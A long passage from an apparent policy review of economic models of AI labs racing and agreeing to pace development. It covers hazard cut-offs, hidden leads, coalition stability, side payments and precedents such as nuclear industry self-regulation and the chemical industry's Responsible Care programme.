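The lower cut-off comes from comparing a year of joint pacing with a year of joint racing. Pacing avoids a hazard of h and gives up (1 − g)(α − β) of profit growth. Below the cut-off, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, and either lab can secure at least the value of joint racing by racing, so no promise to pace will hold.

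The upper cut-off applies to a leader whose rival will race no matter what. For each year that the leader slows to speed g, it avoids a hazard of h but loses (1 − g)α of growth in its profits, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if h exceeds (1 − g)α. A lab that is level with its rival can't reduce the risk by slowing alone, because the rival then sets the frontier.

Between the cut-offs, both labs would be better off pacing but can still get stuck in a race, as in the stag hunt. In the paper's example with a rising hazard, a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up, hoping to change the rival's behaviour. If the rival races on, the leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

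Restraint can also start too late to be in the labs' interest. Suppose the hazard is 0.10 and the two labs are level but already above the threshold. Restraint would then require them to pause and bear the risk until safety catches up. If that would take longer than about 2.3 years, racing is worth more to both labs, and even the pacing profile prescribes it.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because it reduces the growth the labs give up by slowing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cut-off would fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and the upper from 0.15 to 0.06, so a hazard of 0.10 would then rule out the racing profile.

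The best outcome for the two firms may still be unsafe for everyone else. When r + h is less than α and the hazard is between the cut-offs, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing, with one waiting while the other races. Each earns more than it would from pacing along the threshold, but the leading firm runs above the threshold and puts both at risk. In the model, the only harm from a disaster is the firms' lost profits. Firms that also cared about harm to the public would find pacing more attractive.

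### What a hidden lead does to pacing

Labs usually finish a model some time before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag of L years, during which a new model is invisible to the rival, earns nothing and poses no danger. A lab that secretly switches to full speed can gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out, and the rival can never catch up if both race afterwards.

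In the example with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, cheating with a lag of L years is worth 10 − 5e^(−0.1L) at a hazard of 0.10. This value is 5 with no lag and approaches 10 as the lag grows. Cheating becomes better than pacing when L exceeds about 4.1 years, a threshold that depends heavily on how dangerous the race is.

| Hazard | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Longest lag at which pacing can hold (years)** | 0.7 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 13.1 |

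Above the upper cut-off of 0.15, pacing can hold at any lag, and below 0.05 it can't hold even at the shortest. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high, because neither lab can reduce the danger by falling behind.

The tolerable lag is several years here because the rivalry is mild. With these numbers, a year of a competitor's full-speed work cuts a lab's profit by about 18 percent. Suppose that α is 2 and β is 1.9. A year of its own work then multiplies a lab's profit by about seven, and a year of its rival's work cancels nearly all of that gain. The difference between α and β is still 0.1, so joint pacing and joint racing are worth exactly what they were before. At a hazard of 0.10, however, the longest tolerable lag falls from about four years to less than four months. Two labs could agree that pacing is better than racing and still be unable to sustain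 it, because winning customers from each other is so profitable.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through embedded evaluators. They assume that a hidden model does nothing until its release, which probably understates the problem, because a lab that uses its unreleased model to speed up its own research can build a larger lead in the same time.

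### Earlier models of the race

Researchers modelled an AI race long before the labs began to discuss pacing. In the best-known early model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams compete once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity (e) measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

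Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n equally careful teams cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and reduces it to 60 percent with five.

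The risk in this race rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to skimp on safety. The apparent contradiction with Fudenberg and Koh arises because the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong the competitors are before making a single choice, and nobody can respond to that choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see what a rival has done and can change course, so one lab's restraint can depend on the other's.

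Later models changed other parts of the set-up. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds. Safe development is slower and more expensive, but a disaster hurts only the lab that skipped the precautions, so a careless lab can harm a careful one only by winning the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster hurts both firms. The race also has no finish line, so a firm can stop advancing and still earn money from what it has built.

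The threat of a shared disaster doesn't guarantee restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that hits winner and loser alike cancels out of each player's decision about whether to move first, so players race however bad it would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms may still race for the same reason: if the rival will race anyway, holding back doesn't prevent the disaster. The conclusions differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down in response to each other, so one lab's restraint can change the total risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that starting a race makes opponents more likely to race.

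### When a lab doubts that its rival would ever stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) begins from this exchange. In its model, stopping is permanent, and a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped.

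Even if each firm learns of the other's moves immediately, both keep going after danger appears, possibly until the risk of another step outweighs what a firm would gain by pulling ahead of a rival that stands still. If they learn of each other's moves too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival notices, while remaining exposed to disaster.

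In the July model, a rival may also be a "crazy type" that will never stop. One of two sensible firms can then stop first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date. Quick detection helps the firm that stops first, because a sensible rival will follow sooner. But it undermines the agreed date, because a firm can race past it, wait for news that its rival has stopped, and then stop too. The faster the news comes, the less the firm loses by waiting.

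Improving detection can make matters worse before it makes them better. In one calibration with a very high hazard, each firm gives only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, stopping on an agreed date is an equilibrium when detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average. When it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Real labs can resume training after a pause, so stopping first is less of a gamble for them than in the model, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every improvement in monitoring will help.

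### More than two labs

At least five companies could claim to be at the frontier, but most of these models assume only two. Whether the number matters depends on what the labs can see and how they can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument that firms eventually stop extends to any number of firms, provided that each immediately sees when any other stops. In Ivaldi and colleagues' pricing model, cooperation gets steadily harder as firms are added, because each firm has a smaller share of the joint profit to lose and more rivals to take customers from. To cooperate, n identical firms need a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n, which rises from 0.5 for two firms to 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six. Unequal shares also make cooperation harder. In a market of two, a firm with a 20 percent share needs a discount factor of at least 0.8.

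In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) gives illustrative numbers for a race between several labs for a commercial prize. The race takes place during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan takes the starting assumptions from a published scenario in which three labs at full speed finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

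| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two labs racing** | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| **Three labs racing** | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| **Four labs racing** | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| **Three labs under a common rule** | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In Gan's model, each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. As more labs join, that share shrinks and each lab faces more rivals for the prize. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

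These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. They probably overstate how hard restraint is for labs that watch one another, because each lab in Gan's model chooses one speed for the whole takeoff and can't change it when a rival cheats, so threats of retaliation play no part. When many labs can respond to one another and some may not join an agreement, the question becomes how large a coalition can be.

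### Safety progress that depends on the labs

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the labs do. But labs do much of the safety research themselves, with the same chips and some of the same people they use to build more capable models. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model this trade-off between speed and safety. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed and less to safety. They also find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) has a negative expected value for them.

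If competition slows safety work, it also makes pacing harder to sustain. In the worked case, a hazard of 0.06 allows pacing when g is 0.5. If g were only 0.2, the lower cut-off would be 0.08, so at the same hazard racing would still be an equilibrium but pacing would not. Labs can also free ride on each other's safety research.

More safety work can also encourage labs to go faster. When Gan raises every lab's spending on safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the racing labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the compute from customers. The extra safety work is still well worth doing, because the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the risk would fall further if the labs didn't speed up. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. Gan concludes that the audits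 in the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, may reduce risk but would leave each lab with as much to gain from going faster as before.

The assumption could also fail in the other direction. If researchers need more capable AI models to make progress on safety, slowing the frontier would also make the threshold move more slowly, and pacing would help less than the model implies.

### Labs that disagree about the danger

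Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that, in the worked case, Lab A estimates the hazard at 0.10 and Lab B estimates it at 0.03. A would then value racing at 5 and pacing at 6.7. B would value racing at 7.7, so it would race even if it fully believed A's promise to pace. Threatening a permanent race would not deter B, because B expects to do better in one.

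How high a lab's estimate of the chance of doom must be to make pausing worthwhile depends on what its leaders think they could win. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates this threshold for a single contest. If the other side pauses, a lab that builds superintelligence gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, while a lab that also pauses gets zero. Pausing is better if q is greater than W/(W + D), which turns the race into a stag hunt. The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad, and 50 percent if the two are equally large.

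According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero" and Hassabis that it is "probably non-negligible". The post treats these statements as evidence that cooperation is feasible, because cooperation depends on D being many times larger than W. One reader objected that a leader might expect superintelligence to let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. For such a person, W could be enormous, and a 10 percent risk might not make pausing attractive.

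Labs also have to guess what their rivals believe. In the worked case, A can rely on B only if A is confident that B puts the hazard above 0.05. B could publish its estimate, but a lab that wants its competitors to slow down has a reason to overstate the hazard. Evidence that A can check itself, such as test results on B's models, would be more convincing.

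## How many members can a voluntary agreement hold?

When more than two labs are involved, a lab can stay out of an agreement among the others and still benefit from the added safety without sharing the burden. The two-lab models leave out this option. Economists have worked out how many parties will join anyway, first for price-fixing cartels and later for environmental treaties.

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, considered an industry in which some firms form a cartel and cut output to raise the price. The other firms sell as much as they like at that price, so they always earn more than the members. A member may still prefer to stay, because the price would fall if it left. A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

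With a finite number of identical firms, a stable cartel always exists. One can be found by starting with one firm and adding another whenever an outsider would gain by joining, until no outsider would gain or every firm is in. The cartel may be small, and in one example from the paper it has three members in any industry of four or more firms. If there are ten firms, the example's cost and demand curves imply that each member earns 2.3 percent more than under competition, and each outsider 4.7 percent more. A member's gain would fall to 2.0 percent if it left, and an outsider's would fall to 4.2 percent if it joined as the fourth member. If all ten firms joined, each would earn 33 percent more than under competition.

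### Ten identical labs

The economist Scott Barrett used the same two tests to study treaties. In his model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), signatories choose what is best for them as a group, and everyone else acts alone. He also assumes that signatories always keep their word, which isolates the decision to join.

Suppose there are ten identical labs. Holding back takes 3.5 from a lab's payoff and adds 1 to every lab's payoff, including its own. If k labs hold back, each of them gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k. A lab that holds back alone loses 2.5. Two or three labs would also lose by holding back together, so an agreement leaves its members better off only if it has at least four.

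| Members | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each member gets** | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| **Each outsider gets** | 0 | 4 | 5 | 7 | – |
| **A member that leaves gets** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The only stable coalition in which labs hold back has four members. If one leaves, the other three stop holding back, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. A fifth lab's payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5 if it joined. In any larger agreement, a member gains 2.5 by leaving because the others continue to hold back. The four-member agreement gives the ten labs a combined payoff of 26, compared with 65 if all ten held back.

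Every lab would rather be one of the six that stay out. If the labs announce their choices in turn, the first six refuse and the last four have to join, so a lab benefits from refusing early. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Such a refusal can shift the burden to other labs, whatever its motive.

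In Barrett's model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit it gives each party. Lowering the cost in the ten-lab example can therefore have the unwelcome effect of reducing the number of members.

| Cost of restraint to a lab | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members of the stable coalition** | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
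| **Total gain if all ten hold back** | 85 | 65 | 35 | 5 |
| **Total gain from the stable coalition** | 17 | 26 | 24.5 | 5 |

When restraint requires little sacrifice, two of the ten labs can benefit from it by themselves, so the other eight stay out. All ten stay in when the sacrifice is almost as large as the benefit, because the agreement would collapse if anyone left, but they gain very little. The main finding of the treaty literature, according to Sartzetakis (2022), *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices*, is that stable agreements either have few members or improve matters very little. The finding goes back to Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*.

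Barrett warned against carelessly applying his 1998 theory to companies. Firms can sign a contract that a court can enforce if the law allows them to cooperate, and they can't negotiate openly if it doesn't. Labs that make voluntary pledges have no contract to enforce, so they are in much the same position as states. The model also implies that perfect auditing would not enlarge the coalition, because in the example all four members already keep their promises and the six outsiders have made none.

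### A clause that requires all ten

Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement binds no one until a stated number of parties have joined. Suppose the labs set the number at ten and nine have signed. The tenth gets 6.5 by signing and 0 by staying out, because nobody holds back without its signature. Without the clause, it would get 9 by staying out. Every other lab is in the same position, so all ten join.

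The clause works only if the tenth lab believes that the other nine would abandon the agreement if it refused to sign. But they can drop the clause and hold back anyway, which gives each of them 5.5 instead of 0. The tenth lab then gets 9, so a lab that foresees this will not sign. The same reasoning defeats any clause that requires five to nine members. With a clause that requires four, the threat to abandon the agreement is believable, because the remaining three labs would each lose 0.5 by holding back, but four labs would have joined without a clause.

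Barrett finds that repeated play doesn't raise the limit if members can renegotiate. Suppose one of the ten labs breaks the agreement and then makes amends by holding back while the others race. Each of the other nine gets a payoff of 1 in every period of punishment, but would get 6.5 by forgiving the offender at once. With these payoffs, punishment is in the punishers' joint interest only if there are at most four labs altogether.

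The threat to dissolve the agreement is much more believable if partial restraint achieves nothing. Suppose a disaster at any lab would hit all ten, as in the stag hunt, and restraint is worth 10 to each lab if all of them practise it and nothing otherwise. If nine labs carried on without the tenth, they would lose 3.5 each, so they would stop, and the tenth lab knows this. A clause requiring all ten labs to take part then works, provided they all see the danger in the same way. If one of them thinks the risk is negligible, it can use the clause to block the agreement.

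A lab that hopes to free ride may still accept a strict minimum-participation clause before anyone has joined. If it doesn't know whether it will end up inside or outside the agreement, it can expect an average payoff of 2.6 from the four-member agreement and 6.5 from a credible clause requiring ten members. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* models a negotiation over both the clause and the membership, and finds that countries form a partial coalition held together by a binding clause. Barrett (1998) is more doubtful. Because most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, he suggests that the clauses usually help willing parties coordinate but do little to deter free riders.

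### When one lab can pay the others

Real labs differ in size and in what they stand to lose. Labs can therefore form what Olson called a "privileged" group, in which one member gains enough from the shared good to supply it alone. Suppose each lab's restraint is worth 4 to Lab A, which has a very large business to protect, and still 1 to each of the others. Lab A will hold back even if no other lab does, because it gains 4 from its own restraint and gives up only 3.5.

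A can do better with side payments, meaning money, chips or anything else a party accepts in return for joining. Each other lab loses 2.5 by holding back, so A could pay it slightly more than that and still gain almost 1.5. If A paid all nine, it would end up with about 14, compared with 0.5 if it held back alone.

Side payments are less reliable among equals. In the original example, the four members would gain a total of 4 if a fifth lab joined, and the fifth would lose 2.5, so they could compensate it and still gain. But one of the original four could then leave without ending the agreement. That lab would get 4 by leaving, compared with about 0.9 if it stayed and paid its share. The payment enlarges the coalition only if the original members have bound themselves to stay.

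The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had members with unequal stakes. Barrett (1998) argues that a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have adopted one on its own. The difficulty was attracting poorer countries, which required side payments, and stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. To keep production from moving, the parties threatened trade sanctions.

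### Linking restraint to something else

Issue linkage ties an agreement to another matter the parties care about, such as trade. In the ten-lab example, a member of any agreement with more than four members gains 2.5 by leaving. All ten labs would therefore stay if only members received a benefit worth more than 2.5, or if outsiders faced a penalty of more than 2.5.

Sanctions usually hurt more as more parties apply them. Suppose each member that refuses to deal with an outsider lowers that outsider's payoff by 0.5. Four members impose a penalty of 2, which is too small to bring in a fifth. Six members impose a penalty of 3, so the remaining labs would rather join, and the agreement grows to ten. The agreement can therefore settle at either four or ten members.

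A clause requiring seven signatories could get the agreement past the size at which it would otherwise stall, even if the threat to let it lapse isn't credible. If six labs have signed, the seventh gets 3.5 by signing. If it refuses, it gets 0 if the agreement lapses and 3 if the others go ahead without it and impose sanctions. The example assumes that sanctions cost nothing to impose, but a company that refuses to trade gives up business.

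*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a proposal of this kind for states. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both adopted the rule, countries that stayed out would risk losing access to the most advanced products.

Members can also form a club, which offers benefits that outsiders cannot share, such as access to one another's testing tools. A club has no free riders, but its members may still resist limits on how fast they develop AI, so the organisers have to reserve the benefits for members who accept those limits.

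*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme of this type for two or more labs. A voluntary broker pairs labs that want to share computing power and data, charges them a fee that funds safety research, and excludes labs that bypass it. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a lab before a fee of 2, the lab makes one deal a year, and it values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's. If it bypasses the broker, it saves 2 once but loses future deals worth 72 after fees. However, sharing speeds up the labs, so the fee must be high enough to cover the added danger. Kapelko also finds that the scheme can backfire if the research it funds makes models more capable.

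### What recent AI models add

Gan's three-lab model does not include labs' decisions about whether to join an agreement, but it does estimate the effect of one lab's restraint. If one lab adopts the pace that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if the rule binds all three labs.

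When more labs are racing, one lab's slowdown can make its rivals speed up. In Gan's model, when one of N labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize for commercial leadership is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps without winning it. That multiple is 3 with three labs, 8 with four, and 15 with five. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about leading by example. In their model of many competing firms, a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer approach leads its competitors to slow down, and all of them can end up better off, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). The main difficulty is making the commitment credible. They also find that when there are few competitors, giving each more resources can make the race safer.

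Joint restraint also becomes less attractive when more labs compete for one prize. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, extended the two-player race game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* to up to five players. With their payoffs, joint safety is better for everyone only when the risk of disaster exceeds 13 percent with two players, 20 percent with three, 26 percent with four and 33 percent with five. The threshold rises because each player has a smaller share of the prize to protect.

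When Pham and colleagues had language models play the game, unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. The pattern differed across models, and some could recite the rules but did not keep track of the state of the race. These results are therefore weak evidence about how companies would behave.

### Few labs and strict terms, or many labs and mild ones

A voluntary agreement can hold a few labs to strict terms or many labs to mild ones. Recruiting more labs makes strict terms harder to get, because a reluctant lab will usually join only if the terms are weaker. A lab that has signed a mild agreement can also cite it as a reason not to sign a strict one.

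Which design is safer depends on how much risk each lab poses. Suppose four of ten labs join a strict agreement and each cuts its chance of causing a disaster by 90 percent, while a mild agreement would get all ten to cut theirs by 30 percent. The table gives the chance that at least one of the ten labs causes a disaster in a year, if their risks are independent.

| | No agreement | Strict, four labs | Mild, ten labs |
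|---|---|---|---|
| **Each lab starts at 5%** | 40% | 28% | 30% |
| **Four leaders start at 9%, the other six at 1%** | 35% | 9% | 26% |

The strict and mild agreements do about equally well if all the labs are equally dangerous. If the four leading labs pose most of the danger, the strict agreement is far better, as long as the other six don't catch up. But if the leaders' restraint helps those six grow until each poses a 5 percent risk, the total risk under the strict agreement rises to 29 percent, which is higher than under the mild one.

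A broad agreement is therefore more useful when outsiders can quickly take the members' place. It can also establish common measurements that a stricter agreement would need later. However, labs may sign it because it changes nothing. Barrett (1998) recounts a similar argument about treaties. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries have a good record of compliance because they avoid agreements that demand much. Abram and Antonia Chayes attributed that record to a norm that states keep their promises. Barrett replied to both sides that free riding by countries that never sign may be a bigger problem than cheating by those that do.

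The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are an example of the broad design. Signatories to the ten principles for responsible development include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The planned Standards Authority would start with fewer members and could set more exact rules, such as benchmarks for judging whether each company has kept its public commitments.

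### Labs that are behind

A lab that is behind has little reason to accept an agreed pace and may also be more willing to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead.

A limit on capability would be easier for a lab that is behind to accept, because it could keep developing at full speed until it reached the limit. The pacing profile in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* likewise lets the firm behind catch up. The leaders then give up their lead, and the agreement may also be less stable, since a small secret advance would put any lab in front once all of them are level. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) usefully tests agreements between two states by how much the first to defect would improve its chance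 of winning the race.

### Chip suppliers

A chipmaker can profit from its customers' race to train frontier models without competing in it. *(Un)stable vertical collusive agreements* applies the tests for internal and external stability to coalitions that include both suppliers and the firms they supply. An agreement that includes a chipmaker must therefore leave the chipmaker better off inside than outside.

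Pacing would not necessarily hurt a chip supplier. In Gan's model, labs that cut back on capability research use their chips to serve customers instead, so chip sales need not fall. If members did buy fewer chips, the supplier would have a reason to offer the surplus to outsiders at a lower price, which would help them catch up. The supplier could also make an agreement much stronger by selling advanced chips only to members, but it would lose those sales to everyone else.

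A supplier unwilling to limit its sales might help in other ways. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes a treaty model with "supporters" as well as members and free riders. A supporter backs the agreement but sets its own emissions, as a free rider does. A chipmaker could similarly pay for the tools that labs need to check one another's computing.

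### Open-weight developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run and modify the models. The developer then can't control what users do with them, and joining an agreement later doesn't remove the copies already in circulation. Members can threaten to exclude the developer from their products, but this may also have little effect if it has a good enough model of its own.

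Openness could in principle reduce the need for an agreement. If every lab in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan calls this open source "in its ideal form" and says real releases fall short because they are delayed, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A company that releases a finished model's weights but keeps its research methods secret does not create the conditions for this slowdown.

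### Labs in other countries

A group of American labs can't bind Chinese ones, and restraint in the United States alone may make the world less safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries and finds that some domestic pacing rules raise global risk because they slow the leading country late in the race, when the other can catch up at a high level of capability. An agreement between the two countries may not last either. As each has less time to respond to a secret advance by the other, they need more monitoring, and eventually they may need more than they are willing to accept.

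*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats the United States and China as indispensable members. This would work like a minimum-participation clause that names particular parties, which makes more sense than requiring only a certain number of members when two countries are far ahead. The commentary also singles out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and whose political status complicates any treaty that includes China.

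Rival blocs might form separate agreements instead. Each agreement would then have to meet the further condition that no member wants to switch to the other bloc. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that Barrett's pessimistic result still holds with two agreements when there are many players. AI labs might find it easier to agree within two blocs, but each bloc would still have to worry about the other's pace.

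## What kept rival firms together in other industries?

Economic models suggest several ways to hold rivals to an agreement, but they can't show which ones work among real companies. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, price-fixing cartels and stockbrokers have all held together for years, though their rules and results differed widely.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another, because they had realised that an accident at a badly run plant could ruin even well-run ones. INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The quotation is from the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), as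 quoted in Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008).

Nuclear plant operators also had a financial reason to stay together. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay, and they can owe well over $100 million per reactor. The commentator Jack Devanney says the operators in effect insure one another, and that a US plant outside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

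Around 2011, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, and each inspection took five or six weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other operators. They give each plant a numerical grade, and a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premiums. Chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private annual meeting. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages plant staff to be frank but prevents the public from checking its work. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists the grades, the premiums, the confidentiality and pressure from other operators among the reasons it works.

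Some members challenged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in its first five years, according to a presentation by the former nuclear executive Michael Wallace. Senior executives then reviewed the institute and gave it more authority. If a plant's managers ignore a bad report, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and in early 1988 it sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management. Within months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired.

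The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives more force to criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The NRC also inspects plants itself, and in 1991 Congress's auditors at the GAO found no evidence that it relied on INPO's evaluations instead.

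American reactors produced a little over half of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews, gives INPO much of the credit for the industry's safety improvements. INPO's contribution is hard to determine because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years and every operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Jeff Place of INPO gives most of the credit to the utilities' staff in an interview with the American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had noticed.

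E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now plans fewer inspections at power plants, and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Fewer inspections are risky if operators take the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, seriously partly because they fear the NRC.

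### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the decade with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

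The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices. The codes called for a programme to reduce waste, for example, but each firm chose how much to cut. Firms assessed their own progress once a year. King and Lenox found that the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and they quote a board member who described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

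King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than non-members, using emissions reports that 3,606 plants filed with the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. They counted a firm as improving if the average score of its plants fell from one year to the next, with larger plants counting for more.

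On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also looked at each firm's total toxic emissions. After 1990, the rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while the members' rate rose by only about 2.

The evidence that membership did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did no good. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test is weak because few firms joined or left. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more fully. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period.

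Large, well-known firms were more likely to join, as Olson's theory predicts for firms with the most at stake. Firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join. Since nobody inspected members, such a firm could join to appear clean.

Members did benefit from Responsible Care. Barnett and King find that after Bhopal, an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to others in the industry than it had before, and that this effect weakened once the programme was in place. A coalition that protects its members' reputations can therefore last without changing how they behave, and may even reduce the pressure on them to change.

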